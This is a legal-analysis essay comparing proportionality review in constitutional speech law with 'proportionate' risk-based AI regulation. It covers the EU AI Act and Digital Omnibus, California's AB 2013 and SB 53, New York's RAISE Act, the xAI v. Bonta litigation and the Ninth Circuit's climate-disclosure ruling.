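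*Proportionality and Constitutional Culture* (2013), by Moshe Cohen-Eliya and Iddo Porat, traces the difference to legal culture. They argue that German officials must justify everything they do and judges check the justification, while Americans are warier of the state and expect courts to enforce constitutional limits on its authority. If that is right, the U.S. Supreme Court could adopt every step of proportionality review and still rule much as it does now. But *Holder* is hard to reconcile with their theory, because a court that distrusted the state in general would not have accepted the government's judgment so readily. Israel's court, by contrast, examined its own army's map.

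Frederick Schauer, in *The Exceptional First Amendment* (2005), argues that the United States is exceptional in both method and result, because it protects hate speech and false statements about public figures that nearly every other democracy restricts. Elsewhere he suggested that fixed categories may come with age, as a court that has decided thousands of speech cases turns its earlier weighing into rules. The unanimous judgment in *R.A.V.* supports his point about results, since four justices rejected the majority's reasoning about content and still voted to strike down the ordinance.

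### Three rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is the wording of the right. Germany's constitution allows laws that protect young people, among others, to limit free expression, and the First Amendment has no such provision. This probably explains some of the difference over video games, but wording doesn't explain much in general. Japan's guarantee of free speech is nearly as unqualified as the American one, yet Japanese courts usually defer to the government. Australia has no express free speech clause in its constitution, yet most of its judges use proportionality.

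Judges' trust in the state is a better explanation. It fits the D.C. Circuit's annoyance that the FDA wanted every cigarette pack to be a "mini billboard" for the government's message, and the EU court's willingness to rely on guidelines that governments had written. But it can't be the whole explanation, because trust varies by subject, and American judges trust officials more on terrorism than on tobacco.

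How lawmakers write the law matters at least as much as which test the courts apply. Canada's Parliament lost in court in 1995, redrafted the law, collected evidence and won in 2007. The FDA lost in 2012, replaced the pictures, changed the rule's aim and won on free speech in 2024. Vermont lost with a narrow privacy law, and a broader one might have survived. In each case the government knew, or soon learned, what its courts would demand. Part of the difference in results between legal systems therefore comes from how the laws were first drafted, and governments can reduce it by reading the rulings carefully.

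The test still affects the result. Breyer's votes are hard to explain otherwise, and so is the Fifth Circuit's open statement that the choice of test decided its case. The fourth premise is true of some rules but not others.

### A rule for predicting the gap

In the cases, the gap is widest when a law depends on what a message says and people dispute the opinion or the harm. It is narrowest when a law regulates conduct, ownership or data for reasons unrelated to a message, especially national security.

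| Kind of rule | Likely result in the US | Likely result under proportionality review | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a message or opinion (hate speech) | Falls | Usually stands | Wide |
| Limit on content because of a disputed harm (violent games) | Falls unless the evidence is strong | Stands if the lawmakers' view is reasonable | Wide |
| Duty to publish a statement (tobacco warnings) | Stands if judges see plain fact, probably falls if they see opinion | Usually stands | Depends on the wording |
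| Limit on selling or using data (prescription records) | Depends on whether the law singles out certain speakers or uses | Usually stands | Moderate |
| Control of conduct or foreign ownership for security (TikTok) | Usually stands | Usually stands, perhaps with a time limit or in a milder form | Narrow, sometimes reversed |

The rule covers only final rulings on rights. An American law can also fail because an agency exceeded its powers or skipped a procedure, as happened with the tobacco warnings, or it can be on hold for years before a court decides the main question. For the top two rows, Winkler's figure suggests that roughly one American law in five survives. The other rows are based on a handful of cases, and the third is the least certain because two appeals courts disagreed about pictures that the companies considered nearly identical.

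It would count against the rule if an American court upheld a limit on a disputed message despite weak evidence and the lack of a security aim, or if European or Canadian courts repeatedly struck down duties to disclose plain facts.

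## Two meanings of "proportionate" in AI regulation

In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the EU endorsed a "pro-innovation and proportionate governance and regulatory approach" to AI. The signatories included the United States, where judges refuse to balance competing interests in speech cases, and China, where judges cannot review statutes. Both could sign because "proportionate" has two meanings, and the one in the declaration has little to do with the proportionality review that judges conduct in Germany or Canada.

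Regulatory proportionality is the policy idea that compliance burdens should match risk. For example, software that reads X-rays should need a lot of paperwork and a spam filter none. Those who complain that a rule is disproportionate in this sense are usually companies objecting to its cost. Proportionality review is a test of whether the state may limit someone's right. That right may belong to a company, a user, or someone who has never heard of the product.

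### One rule, two verdicts

Suppose a country makes the companies behind its most capable chatbots keep every conversation for a year, so that the police can search them if someone used a chatbot to plan an attack. The law covers only models that scored worryingly high on tests of dangerous abilities. It exempts small firms and costs little, because the companies already store most conversations. As regulation, it matches burden to risk very well.

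An EU court would probably strike down such a law anyway. The law would require storing the conversations of millions of users whom nobody suspects of anything, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses and their marriages. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court of Justice annulled a directive on phone and internet records largely because it covered people under no suspicion, and those records did not even include what people had said.

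The opposite also happens. The AI Act originally required every company that develops or uses AI to ensure that its staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", which covered a florist with a chatbot as well as a hospital. EU lawmakers relaxed this duty in the Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law that also added the ban on undressing tools, and companies now only have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, with no particular level to reach. The lawmakers' reasons, given in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), were that strict literacy duties did not suit every kind of company and weighed most on smaller ones. The old duty was a poor fit for most of the companies it covered, but a judge would almost certainly have upheld it because it hardly touched anyone's rights.

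The Omnibus uses "proportionate" in both senses within a few pages. In recital 14 (recitals are the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law), the lawmakers defend the ban on undressing tools, which limits free expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They conclude that the limits "respect the essence" of those rights and "are proportionate". Recital 22 is about a registration form. Some companies with a system on the high-risk list may decide that it poses no significant risk, but they still have to enter it in an EU database. The lawmakers wanted to make this duty "more proportionate" by shortening the form.

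### How the AI Act combines them

In recital 26 of the AI Act, EU lawmakers say that a "proportionate and effective" set of rules needs a risk-based approach, in which duties grow with the estimated risk. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and sorts AI systems into four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, building face databases by scraping the internet | Nobody may sell or use them |
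| High risk | Hiring tools, credit scoring, exam grading, AI in medical devices | Risk management, good data, records, human oversight, accuracy |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, video games | Nothing new |

Fines follow the same order. They can reach 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover for a banned practice and 3 percent for breaking the high-risk rules.

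General-purpose models don't fit the tiers, because a tier depends on what a system is used for, and people use these models for many different purposes. The Act therefore sets separate duties for their developers. Developers of models that pose systemic risk have additional duties, such as protecting the model from theft.

The word "proportionate" in recital 26 has its legal source in Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, which forbids the EU to do more than is necessary to achieve the objectives of the EU treaties. A protocol to the treaties requires whoever proposes an EU law to justify it on grounds of both proportionality and subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states can't do the job well enough themselves. The protocol also requires burdens on governments, companies and citizens to be "commensurate with the objective". National parliaments can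 formally object to a proposal, but only on grounds of subsidiarity.

So in the EU, even regulatory proportionality is partly a legal duty. A company can rarely challenge an EU regulation directly, and usually has to wait for a fine or an order and then argue that the rule behind it is invalid. It could claim that the rule goes further than necessary, which the Court of Justice judges by the lenient "manifestly inappropriate" standard that the cigarette warnings passed. It could also claim that the rule violates a Charter right, and for some rights the court is much stricter. A company can make both claims in the same lawsuit and win only one.

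Article 4a, added by the Omnibus, requires companies to apply a test close to the necessity step of proportionality review before any judge does. A developer may need to process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, to find out whether a system discriminates. The article permits this only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and the company must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

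### Are the tiers a way of balancing rights?

Giovanni De Gregorio and Pietro Dunn (2022), in *The European Risk-Based Approaches*, argue that the two ideas are much closer than this. They compare three EU laws. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, each company assesses the risks of its own data processing and chooses its safeguards. The Digital Services Act sorts online services by type and size, and requires the largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess their own risks. For the AI Act, lawmakers assessed most of the risks themselves.

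They argue that all three laws aim for an optimal balance between economic freedom and fundamental rights, and that risk is a proxy for that balance. The laws differ mainly in who weighs the two. On this view, hiring tools are in the high-risk tier because the legislature has already weighed job applicants' rights against developers' freedom and decided that strict duties were justified but a ban was not.

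This explains why EU lawmakers move so easily between the two meanings. But a legislature weighs typical cases, while a court weighs the one in front of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a welfare office's AI system pays a million people one week earlier than before and wrongly cuts off 20 people for a year. A million weeks is about 19,000 years, so on a simple count the gains are nearly a thousand times the losses. A court hearing a case brought by one of the 20 would instead ask whether the office could have spared her at little cost, for example by having a clerk check each case before stopping payment. Complying with every high-risk duty would help the office's defence but would not decide the case.

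Law professor Martin Ebers argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that risk analysis looks at society as a whole, so grave harm to a few people can disappear in the total. He also objects that rights don't come in degrees, because an act either violates a right or doesn't. This goes too far because, although the verdict is yes or no, European judges reach it partly by asking how serious the interference is, and Alexy's formula depends on that kind of grading.

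### How much of the Act follows risk

Ebers supports risk-based regulation. His main complaint is that important parts of the AI Act are not truly risk-based.

The Act has no general requirement to weigh an AI system's benefits. EU medical device law lets a manufacturer accept a risk if the medical benefit outweighs it. That could justify a diagnostic system that makes fewer mistakes but that nobody can fully explain. It is unclear whether the AI Act allows the same reasoning. The evidence behind the Act's risk tiers was also thin. The European Commission, which drafted the Act, admitted that solid evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and relied heavily on public consultations with closed questions. Member states and the European Parliament then added bans and high-risk uses during negotiations, with little explanation.

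The high-risk list works by sector, so it can cover harmless tools, such as one that finds duplicate files, unless the company shows that the tool is harmless. For frontier models, Ebers considers the threshold of 10²⁵ operations a poor measure of danger because smaller models can be just as risky. He attributes the threshold mainly to politics, as France and Germany lobbied to keep their start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it.

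Several of these criticisms are right about the history but weaker as objections to the rules. With a fixed number, a company knows in advance whether the law applies, and assessing every model from scratch could cost more than complying with the duties. The threshold also creates only a presumption, so a developer above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Evidence of the worst harms from frontier models would arrive only after the harms had occurred. Ebers himself thinks the Commission can fix much of this with its existing powers, including the power to revise the threshold or add benchmarks to it.

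EU lawmakers have accepted part of the criticism. Under the Act, AI that serves as a "safety component" of some products counts as high-risk. The Omnibus narrowed that term because the old definition could cover more than "the risk-based approach" justified. It no longer covers features that only assist the user, save time or add convenience.

Even if Ebers were right about everything, the Act would probably survive a court challenge, because a badly drawn risk tier is seldom manifestly inappropriate. Poor regulatory proportionality is a reason to amend a law, but on its own it is a weak ground for annulment.

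### Is the talk of rights only risk management?

A more radical criticism is that rights do not drive the Act at all. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, describe rights language in EU technology law as "managerial, not foundational". They compare EU and US rules on data privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, labour and disinformation. In their view, the EU uses rights as administrative tools for coordinating power across many jurisdictions, limiting disruption and managing geopolitical risk. They advise other countries to stop treating the EU's approach as a moral ideal to copy, though they don't recommend the American model either.

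Ian Gauci, a Maltese lawyer, agrees. In *The European Union's AI Settlement* (2025), he points out that fundamental rights have traditionally protected people against the state, while the Act largely governs dealings between private parties. Human rights advocates see a similar problem but want a different solution. In *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, Leufer and Hidvegi argue that the shift from rights to risk weakens human rights protection, and they expect other countries to follow the EU.

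Both arguments have good replies. Gauci's history leaves out the state's duty in German law to protect people's rights against private threats. Because of that duty, a law about how companies treat people can be a law about rights. The Charter also binds lawmakers whatever their purpose. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the court annulled a directive despite its managerial purpose. That directive was formally an internal-market measure, and the internal market is also the main legal basis of the AI Act.

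Mei and Sag are more convincing about what an individual can do. Someone treated unfairly by a high-risk system can complain to a national authority and, in some cases, ask for an explanation of the decision. The Act gives them no right to compensation, so for that they would have to rely on discrimination law, data protection law or the ordinary law of damages. If EU rules mostly set management requirements, other countries can copy them fairly easily, but copying them won't provide a court that checks them against a charter of rights.

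### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The Omnibus also delayed much of the Act. Companies with AI in the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, the deadline moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines. It did not postpone the duties of frontier model developers.

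In recital 40, the lawmakers attribute the delay to late technical standards and guidance, and to member states that were slow to set up the authorities that enforce the Act. They add that compliance costs could rise so much that keeping the old date would not be justified. They do not give proportionality as the reason. The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), presented the changes as "simplification", but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary for lawyers, described the aim as a "timely, smooth and proportionate" introduction of the Act.

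In substance, though, recital 40 is an argument from regulatory proportionality, since the lawmakers weigh the cost of keeping the date against the benefit. They leave out what job applicants and borrowers lose by waiting sixteen months for the protection. Elsewhere in the Omnibus, they say they are not lowering the level of protection. That is true once the rules apply, but not during the months before. A court would have little to review, because postponing a duty on companies doesn't limit anyone's rights in the usual sense. The only possible ground for a challenge is the state's duty to protect people's rights.

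Critics of the Act's burdens were disappointed too. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU mainly gained time. Finished standards will make compliance cheaper, but a duty that is too heavy for the risk in August 2026 will usually still be too heavy in December 2027.

### The same words without a court behind them

American documents use much of the same vocabulary. In 2023 the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which defines risk almost exactly as the AI Act does, by combining the likelihood of an event with the size of its consequences. But NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, while the EU decided much of that by statute.

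California's frontier law applies the same idea through thresholds. Developers above its computing threshold have some duties, and those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most. New York's RAISE Act also focuses on the largest developers.

A company that finds these thresholds badly drawn has few ways to challenge them in court. Unless the law limits speech or another protected right, courts apply rational-basis review, which almost any threshold passes. American judges do sometimes compare costs with benefits. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency had acted unreasonably when it decided to regulate power plants without considering the cost, but that rule doesn't apply to legislatures. Under an older doctrine, courts can also strike down a state law if its burden on trade between states is clearly excessive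 relative to its local benefits. California's AI law might face such a claim, but in 2023 the Supreme Court made these cases harder to win when it upheld the state's rules on pork from closely confined pigs. President Biden put the words "necessary and proportionate" into a 2022 order on surveillance, but he did so to satisfy the EU's Court of Justice.

International texts are looser still. In the 2019 AI Principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, governments call for systematic risk management suited to each organisation's role. In the Hiroshima code of conduct of October 2023, the G7 countries asked developers to follow eleven actions in line with a "risk-based approach" and left each country to implement them in its own way. Courts cannot test a national law against either document.

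This makes "risk-based and proportionate" easy to agree on. If the G20 adopted a sentence requiring developers of advanced models to take risk-based and proportionate steps to secure them, each delegation could believe that the sentence reflected its own position.

| | What the sentence would probably mean there | What a company could do about a duty out of proportion to its risk |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Duties set by law according to risk | Contest a fine or order, and ask the Court of Justice to declare the rule invalid |
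| Britain | Regulators match burdens to risk | Ask a court to strike down a regulation, but not an Act of Parliament |
| US | Companies manage their own risks, with legal duties for the largest | Little against a statute unless it limits a protected right, more against an agency's rule |
| China | Ministries set the duties and adjust them | Contest a particular fine or order, but not the statute behind it |

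The difference would matter as soon as a company objected. In the EU, a developer whose model is just over the threshold but, on all the evidence, harmless could argue that the full duty is disproportionate in its case. The agreed wording would strengthen that argument because EU judges already have an established way to apply the word "proportionate". In the United States, the same developer, if it had no speech claim, would have no such argument against a statute that copied the EU's threshold. The shared duty would then be stricter for that developer in the United States than in the EU.

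The misunderstanding can also hurt people who took no part in the negotiations. A European negotiator might read "proportionate" as a promise that governments will respect users' privacy when they make companies monitor for misuse, while an American negotiator might read it as a promise not to burden companies too much. If both governments then required chatbot companies to store every conversation, as in the earlier example, the American government would still have kept the promise as it understood it.

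## Rules that make developers disclose

California and the EU both require AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, and both require the largest developers to explain how they will manage severe risks. It is hard to predict how American courts will treat such rules, because judges there tend to uphold a duty to state plain facts and strike down a duty to state an opinion. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, applied that distinction to two climate reporting laws. It is now deciding a case about AI training data.

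### What developers must disclose about training data

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, a developer gives the size of its data in broad ranges, names the large public datasets it used, and states whether it licensed data, used its customers' data or generated data with another model. It also lists the internet domains it scraped most heavily, normally the top 10 percent by volume of content. It does not have to list individual works. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders enforce their rights. Developers also keep more detailed technical documents, which the Commission can request and must treat as confidential.

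California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their own websites. They send nothing to a regulator. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the summary must cover 12 topics, including who owns the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, whether they hold copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. The law applies to systems made available to Californians since 2022, including free ones, and has no exemption for small companies. It sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it by suing under its general law on unfair competition.

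Nobody has defined how detailed California's "high-level summary" must be, and OpenAI's is very general. It sorts the data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. An illustrator could learn from it roughly where the developer got its data, but not whether her drawings were included. The EU's list of domains would help her a little more, because she could look for the site that hosts her portfolio. xAI is trying to overturn California's law, although it is the milder of the two.

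### What developers must disclose about safety

Under the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a developer writes a safety framework and, before releasing a model, a report on that model's risks, evaluation results and safeguards. The developer sends the full versions to the Commission's AI Office and publishes shortened versions only where doing so would help to assess or reduce systemic risks. Developers also report serious incidents to the AI Office, within two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure and within 15 days for some other harms.

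California's SB 53 relies much more on public disclosure. The largest developers must publish the framework itself. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. Companies may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

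Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Every three months, the largest developers must also send the office a summary of the risks from models they use only internally. The public doesn't see these reports or summaries.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in early 2026, follows SB 53 closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 contains transparency requirements for AI developers.

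| Rule | What the regulator gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 (training data) | Detailed technical documents, on request | A summary that follows a fixed template |
| California AB 2013 (training data) | Nothing | A "high-level summary" on 12 topics |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Full framework, full model reports, incident reports | Shortened versions, where necessary |
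| California SB 53 | Incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | Framework and model reports, with redactions |
| New York RAISE Act | Incident reports | Framework and model reports, with redactions |

### xAI v. Bonta

On 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in the federal court for the Central District of California. It claimed that the law violated the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, that the law was too vague, and that making it publish its trade secrets would amount to taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

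The property claim depends on whether the law requires companies to reveal secrets. *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries without apparent difficulty. If the attorney general accepts such general summaries, xAI would have to show that its own would reveal more. However, it helps xAI that the law covers models released before it passed, when developers had more reason to expect that their methods would stay secret.

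Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. He reasoned that courts in the Ninth Circuit apply strict scrutiny to laws that require public disclosure unless the required speech is commercial. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models. xAI had argued that the state's real aim was to root out certain biases in training data, and pointed to a legislative analysis that mentioned bias. Bernal replied that the mention came from a supporter's testimony, and that nothing in the law requires companies to report on bias.

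Bernal then had to choose between the two tests for commercial speech. He seemed inclined to think the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, which would satisfy the lenient *Zauderer* test. But the Supreme Court has used that test mainly for misleading advertisements, and he thought this case was too different. He applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test and concluded that it was too early to say whether the law went further than necessary. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, he also cautioned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later in the case. He paused the trial proceedings while the company appealed.

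On appeal, xAI wants strict scrutiny. According to Popular AI, xAI argues that competitors could use even an incomplete list of its data sources to work out which data to gather. California answers that the company hasn't identified any secret it would have to publish. Harrow and Rashkovich (2026), supporting the law in *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology*, compare the summary to an ingredient label. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another supporting brief that also asks for a relaxed standard of review, because transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

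The ingredient comparison is legally risky for California. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to tell the state what was in each brand. The judges called the law a taking of trade secrets because it let the state publish the lists. California's best answer is probably that AB 2013 requires much less detail than the tobacco law did.

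The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. xAI has meanwhile complied by posting a summary.

The court could affirm Bernal's decision and still seriously weaken other laws, depending on the test it adopts. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers worry about SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis to sue, and a suit can delay a law for years. Rashkovich told Transformer that he expects the courts to lean towards California.

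### The cases behind it

The Supreme Court made disclosure laws harder to defend in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required clinics that counsel women against abortion to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortions. The court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinics' own, and because it considered abortion "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The court added that it was not questioning long-accepted health warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

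The Ninth Circuit extended this reasoning in 2024 in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a suit by Musk's social media company. California had required platforms to report to the attorney general, for publication, how they define and handle hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The judges applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement because it made companies take positions on politically fraught topics. But they suggested that a state could require a platform to publish its existing content moderation policies.

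California's children's design code failed in the same court a few weeks earlier. It required online businesses to report how their products might harm children and how they would reduce the harm. The attorney general could ask to see these reports but had to keep them confidential. The state argued that confidentiality mattered, but the judges disagreed because companies still had to write down opinions the state demanded.

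Scientific warnings have had mixed results in court. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a Berkeley rule that made shops tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines. Scientists disagreed about the danger, but the court found that the rule didn't make shops take sides in a "heated political controversy". California requires cancer warnings for chemicals on a state list, and later panels of the court blocked the warnings for acrylamide, which forms when people fry or roast starchy food, and glyphosate, a weedkiller. Scientists disputed both risks, and the judges treated that dispute as enough to make the warnings controversial.

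In the glyphosate case, *Nawg v. Rob Bonta*, the majority said that California could have spread its message in less burdensome ways than making companies convey it. Judge Mary Schroeder dissented, objecting that the Supreme Court had given no guidance on compelled commercial speech about product safety and that the majority had taken its rule from a case about abortion. Her criticism is fair, because a rule meant to protect people from endorsing a political view now also protects a manufacturer from repeating a disputed scientific finding.

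Some recent cases went against the state, but Oregon has so far successfully defended a 2018 law that makes drug companies report information about their prices to a state agency. The trial court sided with the companies, and the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in 2025. Koh's opinion in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025) treated the reports as commercial speech and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. A request to suspend that ruling was pending in July 2026, so the outcome could still change.

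Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that courts may be separating disclosures that simply tell users how a product works from those that imply the product is harmful or undercut the company's message. This distinction fits most of these cases, but the Berkeley rule survived despite implying that phones might be dangerous. On this reading, training data summaries should be fairly safe. Frontier safety reports are more vulnerable because their subject is how the company's product might kill people.

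### The climate ruling

The Ninth Circuit decided a case that tests almost exactly this distinction, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, on 9 November 2026. Business groups had challenged two California laws from 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

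The trial judge had refused to block either law. While the appeal was pending, the Ninth Circuit put SB 261 on hold, and the business groups then dropped an emergency request to the Supreme Court, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*. The Ninth Circuit divided SB 253 into two parts in its November ruling.

The Ninth Circuit allowed mandatory reporting to proceed for companies' own emissions and those from the electricity and heat they buy. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, treated these figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations and matter to investors. She wrote that "Emissions disclosures function like product warnings in capital markets" (quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). Companies did not have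 to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and left open whether *Zauderer* applied. It also relied on studies showing that mandatory reporting of this kind cuts emissions by about 7 to 8 percent.

The Ninth Circuit majority applied strict scrutiny to the duty to report emissions by suppliers and customers, which was due to start in 2027, and the duty probably fails that test. The majority thought the figures were too loosely connected to a company's own business to be commercial speech, because they describe what other people do. The figures would also be unreliable. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that a company would have to collect them from its suppliers or estimate them from industry averages. The state could instead publish its own estimates or encourage voluntary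 reports.

SB 261, which covers financial risk, probably fails entirely. Companies would have to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and say how climate change should influence their strategy. The judges saw these as value-laden judgments on a contested political subject. They also thought the state could reduce emissions while restricting speech less, for example by regulating emissions directly.

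All three judges agreed about SB 261, but Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked both laws completely, as Stempel (2026) reports in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*. The duty to state plain facts therefore survived by one vote. The ruling is only preliminary, and either side could ask a larger panel to rehear the appeal. The trial judge must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can operate without the part about suppliers and customers. If he finds that it can't, companies may no longer have to report their own emissions either.

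The xAI panel heard argument nine days later, and it normally has to follow the climate ruling. That ruling mostly helps California. A training data summary states facts about the company's own operations, and customers can use it to choose a product, so it looks much more like a report of the company's own emissions than a forecast. The court will most likely affirm Bernal under intermediate scrutiny and leave the question of tailoring for trial.

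### Does the climate ruling reach catastrophic risk?

An opponent of SB 53 could quote the climate ruling almost word for word. A summary of catastrophic risk is a prediction about uncertain future events. Experts and politicians disagree about their likelihood, and the company has to use the state's definition of catastrophe. Many of the scenarios depend on what other people do with the model, much as indirect emissions depend on suppliers and customers. A buyer choosing between two chatbots has little commercial use for an estimate of whether one of them could help a terrorist, since the victims would mostly be someone else.

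The best argument on the other side is that the state can't produce the information itself. In the climate case, the state could have made its own estimates, but California can't estimate what an unreleased model does in a biological weapons test, because only the developer has the model. Voluntary reporting is also a weaker alternative for AI, as Google's late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests.

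SB 53 also leaves more of the judgment to the company than SB 261 did. Each developer sets its own thresholds and reports how it applied them. A company that thinks AI catastrophes are very unlikely can say so in its framework if it explains its reasoning. Requiring this is closer to requiring a company to publish an existing policy, which the *X Corp.* judges seemed willing to allow. Much of a model report consists of results from tests the company has already run. A result such as "Novices with the model completed 40 percent of the steps, and novices without it completed 25 percent" is factual, even if people disagree about what it means.

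The state also has a stronger interest in AI safety disclosures than in climate reports. California defended its climate reports as a way to inform investors and cut emissions, but it lacked evidence that risk reports cut emissions. Preventing mass deaths would almost certainly count as a compelling interest. A court might also defer to the government's view of the danger, as the Supreme Court did in the case about training terrorist groups. In that case, though, the Court deferred to Congress and the State Department on foreign affairs, not to a state.

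Legislators usually regard disclosure as the gentle option, which they choose when they don't yet know enough to require anything more. If judges follow the climate judges in preferring direct regulation, and hold that ordering a company to cut a risk restricts speech less than making it describe the risk, a state that loses a disclosure case has a reason to pass a stricter law.

SB 53 would probably not stand or fall as a whole, because its duties differ so much:

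- **Incident reports** describe past events and go to a state office. They should survive easily.
- **Basic facts about a model**, such as its release date and intended uses, are ordinary product information and should survive too.
- **The safety framework** will probably survive, since it mostly describes the company's own rules. The main danger is the list of topics that the state makes every framework cover.
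- **Public summaries of catastrophic risk** are the most exposed part. A court could easily apply strict scrutiny, and the result after that looks close to even.
- **Summaries of risk from internal use** are an odd case. They go only to the state, which is less intrusive, but nobody can buy a model that a company uses only in-house, so it is harder to call the summary commercial speech.

These guesses apply to the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings don't bind the circuits that include New York and Illinois. In 2001 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, upheld a Vermont rule that made manufacturers label light bulbs containing mercury. It applied the lenient test even though the rule was meant to protect the environment, not to prevent deception. The RAISE Act could therefore survive in New York even if judges in California struck down a law with nearly the same wording.

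### The same duties under the EU Charter

A developer that challenged the EU's disclosure rules would rely on the freedom to conduct a business and on the protection of property and trade secrets. The Court of Justice would ask how badly the duty to disclose harmed those interests and whether a milder duty would work as well. Proving that the rules require the developer to state opinions would hardly help its case.

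The closest ruling so far concerns Amazon's challenge to its duties under the Digital Services Act. The Act requires the largest online platforms to assess risks in areas such as elections, public health and children, and to publish the assessments with confidential parts removed. They must also keep a public archive of the advertisements they show. Amazon argued that the archive would expose confidential information to its competitors. In September 2023 a judge of the EU's lower court suspended the archive duty for Amazon. The Court of Justice lifted the suspension six months later, because a delay could leave the public without the law's protection for years. In November 2025 the lower court dismissed the whole challenge. It accepted that the duties limited Amazon's freedom to conduct a business, but found that preventing serious risks to society justified them.

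The EU requires platforms to publish these risk assessments, which resemble the children's reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked and cover more divisive subjects. California could not require even a confidential version.

The training data summary would be easy to defend in the EU. It serves copyright holders, whose intellectual property the Charter also protects. Giving the summary only to a regulator would not help copyright holders find out whose work a developer used, and the developer can describe most sources in general terms. A company might do better by challenging a particular decision, for instance if the Commission demanded enough detail to reveal how the company selects its data.

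The EU's judges care about who receives information mainly when it concerns individuals. In 2022 the Court of Justice struck down a rule that opened national registers of companies' real owners to the public, though authorities and banks could keep their access. The court thought that letting everybody look up an owner's wealth and investments intruded on private life more than the fight against money laundering required. A duty to publish AI incident reports could have the same weakness if the reports included users' conversations. The Code avoids this by sending the reports to the AI Office.

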